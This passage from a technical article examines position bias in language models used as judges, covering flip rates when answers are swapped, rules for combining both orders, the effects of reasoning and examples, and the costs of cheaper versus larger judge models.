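| One call, better answer always second | 60 | 40 | 0 |
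| One call, random order (on average) | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Both orders, a flip becomes a tie | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Both orders, averaged probabilities, right on half the flips | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Both orders, averaged probabilities, right on 20 of 30 flips | 80 | 20 | 0 |

No rule for combining the two orders can correct the 10 errors the judge makes in both orders. If a tie counts as half right, the conservative rule scores 75%, the same as a single call in random order. Discarding the flips gives 60 right out of 70, or 86%, but only because it leaves out the 30 pairs where the judge's choice changed with the order.

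Randomising the order for each pair therefore removes the average position preference from an overall win rate without a second call. A second call in the opposite order reduces the noise and identifies the verdicts that depend on order. This is more useful when individual verdicts matter, for example when each one decides which answer a user sees.

### Weaker judges gain more from the second order

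In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared two ways of combining the same pair of calls, one in each order. One was to take the most likely verdict from each call and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. The other was to average the probabilities from both calls, then choose a verdict. The judges wrote a short explanation first and could declare a tie, which counted as half right.

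| Judge | Benchmark | Combining verdicts | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 56.7% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 57.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 86.1% | 86.5% |

The two methods give the same result whenever the verdicts in both orders agree, so Llama's gain of 16 to 21 points comes from pairs where the verdicts disagreed. On those pairs, its probabilities often still pointed to the better answer. GPT-4o had few such pairs, so it gained almost nothing. Llama's gain also depends on the prompt. When the prompt didn't allow ties, the gain was about 5 points on RewardBench and 4 on MT-Bench.

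Forcing a winner on every pair increased the average squared error on both benchmarks for Llama with the tie option, because it often turned almost balanced evidence into a fully confident verdict. If the next step can use a number, as reward-model training can, an average of 0.55 should stay 0.55 rather than be converted to a win.

Many users of closed models can't average probabilities. Norman and colleagues note that most of the providers in their study don't expose token probabilities. Users could ask for numerical scores instead, but this changes the prompt and may change the flip rate.

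Shibata and Miyamura tested the conservative rule on student essays from ASAP and on essays from TOEFL11, written by non-native speakers taking an English test. Each judge compared 5,000 pairs of essays per topic, and a small neural network turned the verdicts into marks. The researchers measured agreement with human marks by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The table shows how much agreement changed when they used both orders instead of one.

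| Judge | ASAP flips | ASAP change | TOEFL11 flips | TOEFL11 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | +0.006 | 51.4% | +0.026 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% | +0.005 | 39.0% | +0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | +0.009 | 23.8% | +0.005 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | −0.003 | 10.5% | −0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | +0.004 | 17.0% | −0.003 |

On TOEFL11, the two judges that flipped the most also gained the most, and the two GPT models lost slightly. The pattern is weaker on ASAP, where Llama-3.1-8B gained the most and every change was below 0.01.

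Even the largest gain is small, given that asking in both orders doubles the number of calls. This is probably because the method samples pairs in random order, so each essay appears first about half the time and a preference for one position mostly averages out over thousands of comparisons. The extra calls may be more useful for comparing new pairs, since agreement with human marks rose as the number of pairs increased from 50 to 10,000 with GPT-4o as the judge.

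The weakest judge still scored below the better ones after being asked in both orders. On TOEFL11, Mistral-7B scored 0.536 with both orders, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.664 with one. The most consistent judge didn't always agree best with human marks. On ASAP, Llama-3.1-8B flipped its verdicts about twice as often as GPT-4o, but its agreement with human marks was higher when both were asked in both orders, at 0.670 against 0.653.

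### Keeping only unanimous choices

A stricter way to use several orders is to accept a choice only if the judge makes it in every order. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, tested this with vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input. For each of 300 requests for pictures of scenes from ten countries, the judge picked one of three or four finished images, and it did this three times with the images in rotated positions. People had already rated how well each image matched its request on a scale from 0 to 1.

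The results are for choices among several images, so they aren't directly comparable to flip rates for pairs of text answers. A judge that picked images at random would change its choice across three orders for 89% of sets of three and 94% of sets of four. If it picked at random from a pair of text answers shown in two orders, it would change its choice only half the time.

| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
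|---|---|---|
| Chose the first slot (27.8% expected by chance) | 48.8% | 27.3% |
| Changed its choice across the three orders | 59.7% | 43.0% |
| Rating above random choice, all requests | 0.039 | 0.097 |
| Rating above random choice, unanimous requests | 0.141 | about 0.12 |
| Rating above random choice, other requests | −0.030 | 0.068 |

The 4B model's preference for the first slot could completely determine the result. For one request, a family lunch in Chile, it chose the first image in every order, and its three choices were rated 0.00, 0.50 and 0.83.

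This preference largely disappeared in the 8B model, but that model still changed its choice on 43% of requests. Order probably pushed its choices toward different slots on different requests, and the effects cancelled out in the overall shares. Seo ran the 8B model with compressed weights, but the 4B model with the same compression still favoured the first slot (48.2%), so compression doesn't explain the improvement. He added the 8B test after seeing the main results and treats it as exploratory.

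Requiring unanimity worked well for the 4B model. It kept 121 choices that were far better than random and rejected 179 that were slightly worse than random. For the 8B model, the rejected choices were still clearly better than random on average. Seo concludes that the filter mostly discards good decisions, but the average doesn't prove that most of the individual choices were good. Still, replacing them with random picks would give worse results on average. The filter makes sense for the 8B model only if the rejected requests go to something that chooses better than the model does, such as a person or a stronger judge.

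Asking the 4B model in three orders and taking its most common choice, without rejecting any request, raised its gain from 0.039 to 0.065. One call to the 8B model gave a gain of 0.097. If computation grows in proportion to parameters, three calls to the 4B model use about one and a half times as much computation as one call to the 8B model, so the larger model achieved a larger gain with less computation here. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the results come from one model family on one task.

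Asking a second small judge worked less well than reordering the images. The 4B model and SmolVLM2, a 2.2B model that also favoured early slots, agreed on 59 requests. On those requests, their shared choices were worse than random by 0.060, probably because position, rather than content, often led both models to the same image.

After reordering, the 4B model changed its choice on 62.8% of the requests with the most similar ratings and on 53.6% of those with the widest range. Reordering only the close cases would have missed many unstable choices.

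### Reasoning in place of parameters

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, with and without reasoning mode. Each model judged every pair in both orders. The table averages the published results across the benchmark's four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The last column gives computation relative to the same model without reasoning.

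| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.9% | 62.0% | 2.2 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6% | 77.9% | 1.8 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 times |

Reasoning added about 10 points at each size. With reasoning, the 1.7B model scored almost as high as the 4B model did without it, probably using a little less computation, but the 0.6B model did not catch up with the 1.7B model. On hard chat and safety, the 0.6B model stayed below 50% even with reasoning, no better than always picking the first answer. Reasoning can therefore make up for a moderate difference in size, but not for a model that is too weak for the task.

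Combining three runs of the same prompt was a poor alternative because it tripled the computation but raised the 4B model's average accuracy by less than a point.

Jayarao and colleagues ran their bias tests on the 4B model. Reasoning cut its average flip rate from 16.6% to 8.7%. The rate fell from 23.6% to 3.6% on the reasoning category, which consists of maths and code, and from 27.2% to 20.0% on hard chat, but stayed at 4.8% on ordinary chat. The runs used random sampling, so part of the drop may be due to more repeatable verdicts. The test covered only one model size, so it is unknown whether a smaller judge with reasoning flips as rarely as a larger one without it.

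Li and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes, but on multiple-choice questions. They moved the correct option from A to D and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. The table compares direct answers with answers after the instruction "Let's think step by step", which asks for a chain of thought without turning on reasoning mode.

| Model | Gap, direct answer | Gap, step by step |
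|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 points | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

The 1.7B model depended less on position after working step by step than the 235B model did when answering directly. For these questions, a chain of thought reduced position bias more than increasing total parameters a hundredfold did. But it didn't help every model, and with the same instruction the gaps were often larger in languages other than English. Qwen3-30B's gap was 3.4 points in English and 27.5 in Japanese.

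Li and colleagues tested reasoning mode on two DeepSeek models. It reduced the position effect in V3.2. V4's position effect was already small, and its accuracy was lower with reasoning than without. The researchers suspect that V4 overthought simple questions. Both models are very large, so the test can't show whether reasoning mode would affect a small model the same way.

### Why a chain of thought can also make order effects worse

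Wang, Zhang and Choi seem to find the opposite. They compared the probability that a judge gave an answer in one order with the probability it gave the same answer in the other. In every pairwise setting they tested, leaving out the explanation either reduced the average squared difference between the two probabilities or left it unchanged. The table shows the setting with two options and no tie.

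| Judge and benchmark | Average difference, with and without explanation | Average squared difference, with and without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.086, 0.087 | 0.083, 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.108, 0.132 | 0.100, 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.357, 0.329 | 0.193, 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.312, 0.355 | 0.174, 0.172 |

The squared difference fell in all four rows, but the plain average rose in three of them. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so the explanation mainly increased the number of extreme order effects.

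For example, suppose a judge always gives a probability of 0 or 1 after writing an explanation, and swapping the order reverses its answer on 9 of 100 pairs. The average difference and the average squared difference are then both 0.09. Without an explanation, the judge might shift by 0.3 on 30 pairs. The average difference is still 0.09, but the average squared difference is only 0.027. GPT-4o's two figures with an explanation are almost equal on RewardBench, which fits the first pattern. After writing an explanation, it almost always gave a probability close to 0 or 1, even when swapping the order reversed its answer.

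Neither measure is a flip rate. A shift from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the winner unchanged, while a smaller shift from 0.6 to 0.4 reverses it. Reasoning could therefore reduce the number of flips, as it did for Qwen3-4B, and still make the remaining flips more extreme. Li and colleagues use a third kind of measure, a gap in accuracy, which resembles net position preference because opposite effects can cancel out.

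The tasks and the kind of reasoning also differ. Working through a maths problem can reveal which answer is right, and most of Qwen3-4B's improvement came from maths and code. Explaining why one essay reads better doesn't provide a similar check. Jayarao and colleagues also used models trained by their developer to reason at length, while GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B wrote a brief explanation on request. These differences could explain why the findings differ, but confirming that would require testing one model on the same pairs in each mode and reporting all the measures.

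Reducing position bias doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Without explanations, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench and from 80.0% to 76.5% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 2 points on RewardBench and fell by 1 on MT-Bench. The sensible default for a small judge comparing pairs is to keep the explanation and average over both orders.

### Examples in the prompt

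Adding a few worked examples to the judge's prompt is another option that uses more tokens. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that this raised GPT-4's consistency on near ties from 65.0% to 77.5%, or 10 more consistent pairs out of 80. They cautioned that higher consistency may not mean higher accuracy, and near ties are a poor test of accuracy.

Later results support their caution. Adding seven examples raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.5 points but took about eight times as much computation, whereas reasoning raised it by 10.5 points with 1.8 times as much. Examples can also introduce a position effect. When Li and colleagues added five examples to their multiple-choice prompt, without a chain of thought, the gap grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but fell from 7.8 to 3.4 for Qwen3-32B. It is therefore worth repeating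 the swap test with the examples in place.

### Two cheap calls or one expensive call

In April 2026, OpenAI's list price was $0.75 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4-mini and $2.50 for GPT-5.4. Suppose a user has 10,000 pairs and each prompt is 1,000 tokens long.

| Option | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, one order | 10 million | $7.50 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, both orders | 20 million | $15.00 |
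| GPT-5.4, one order | 10 million | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.4, both orders | 20 million | $50.00 |

Two calls to the smaller model cost 60% as much as one call to the larger. These figures leave out output tokens. Norman and colleagues also leave them out, because their judges' verdicts are short. If a judge writes long explanations or reasoning, output tokens could make up much of the cost.

A smaller judge asked in both orders may be less accurate than a larger judge, even if it is cheaper. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-5.4 matched 83.6% of the human preferences on MT-Bench and 81.2% of the correctness labels on JudgeBench, while GPT-5.4-mini matched 78.8% and 69.6%. Asking in both orders can help GPT-5.4-mini only on pairs where its verdict flips. On JudgeBench, if ties are rare, it is right in both orders on about 59.8% of pairs (its accuracy minus half its flip rate) and flips on another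 19.6%, so even resolving every flip correctly would raise its accuracy to only about 79.4%.

| Judge and method | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one order | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, one order | 78.8% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, both orders, half the flips resolved correctly | 78.8% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, both orders, three quarters resolved correctly | 82.2% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, both orders, all resolved correctly | 85.7% | 79.4% |

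On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4-mini would score slightly below a single call to GPT-5.4 even if it resolved every flip correctly, because it is wrong in both orders on about 21% of pairs. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini would have to resolve about 85% of its flips correctly to match a single call to GPT-5.4. The MT-Bench estimate is rougher because the agreement figures exclude pairs that people called ties, while the flip rate may include them.

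Sending only the flips to GPT-5.4 would still limit accuracy on JudgeBench to at most 79.4%, because the larger model would never judge the pairs that the smaller model gets wrong in both orders. Calling the smaller model twice for every pair, and the larger model once for the 19.6% that flip, would cost about $20 in the example above.

On these numbers, GPT-5.4 is a better choice than GPT-5.4-mini, but a more expensive judge isn't always better. GPT-oss 120B cost $0.15 and matched 85.4% of the JudgeBench labels, a higher share than GPT-5.4. Calling it twice would cost $3 in the same example.

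### Deciding on one's own data

Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum set of checks before using a judge: correct agreement for chance, swap positions, repeat each run at least three times, and use two benchmarks of different kinds. They also set a limit of 0.10 on net position preference for highly repeatable judges. That limit alone is too lenient because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

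To choose between the three ways of spending more, a user can extend these checks to the actual task:

1. Collect about 300 pairs from the task, with the same mix of close and clear cases as the real workload, and label them with human ratings or an answer key. For a judge with 80% accuracy, 300 independent pairs give a margin of error of about 5 points.
2. Run each candidate in both orders with the exact prompt and settings planned for use. Repeat some of the runs without swapping, to see how many flips are due to chance.
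3. For each judge, count the pairs it gets right in both orders, the pairs it gets wrong in both, and the flips. Treat true ties separately.
4. Calculate the smaller judge's best possible result with two orders, which is the share right in both plus all the flips. If the larger judge does better than that with one call, a second order can't close the gap.
5. Otherwise, test the actual rule for combining orders, and try the smaller judge with reasoning. Compare accuracy and total cost, including output tokens.
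6. If only an overall win rate matters, compare these options with one call per pair in random order, and consider spending the savings on more pairs.
7. Repeat the test when the model, prompt or kind of answer changes. Seo's unanimity filter helped one model and was mostly wasteful for the next size up.
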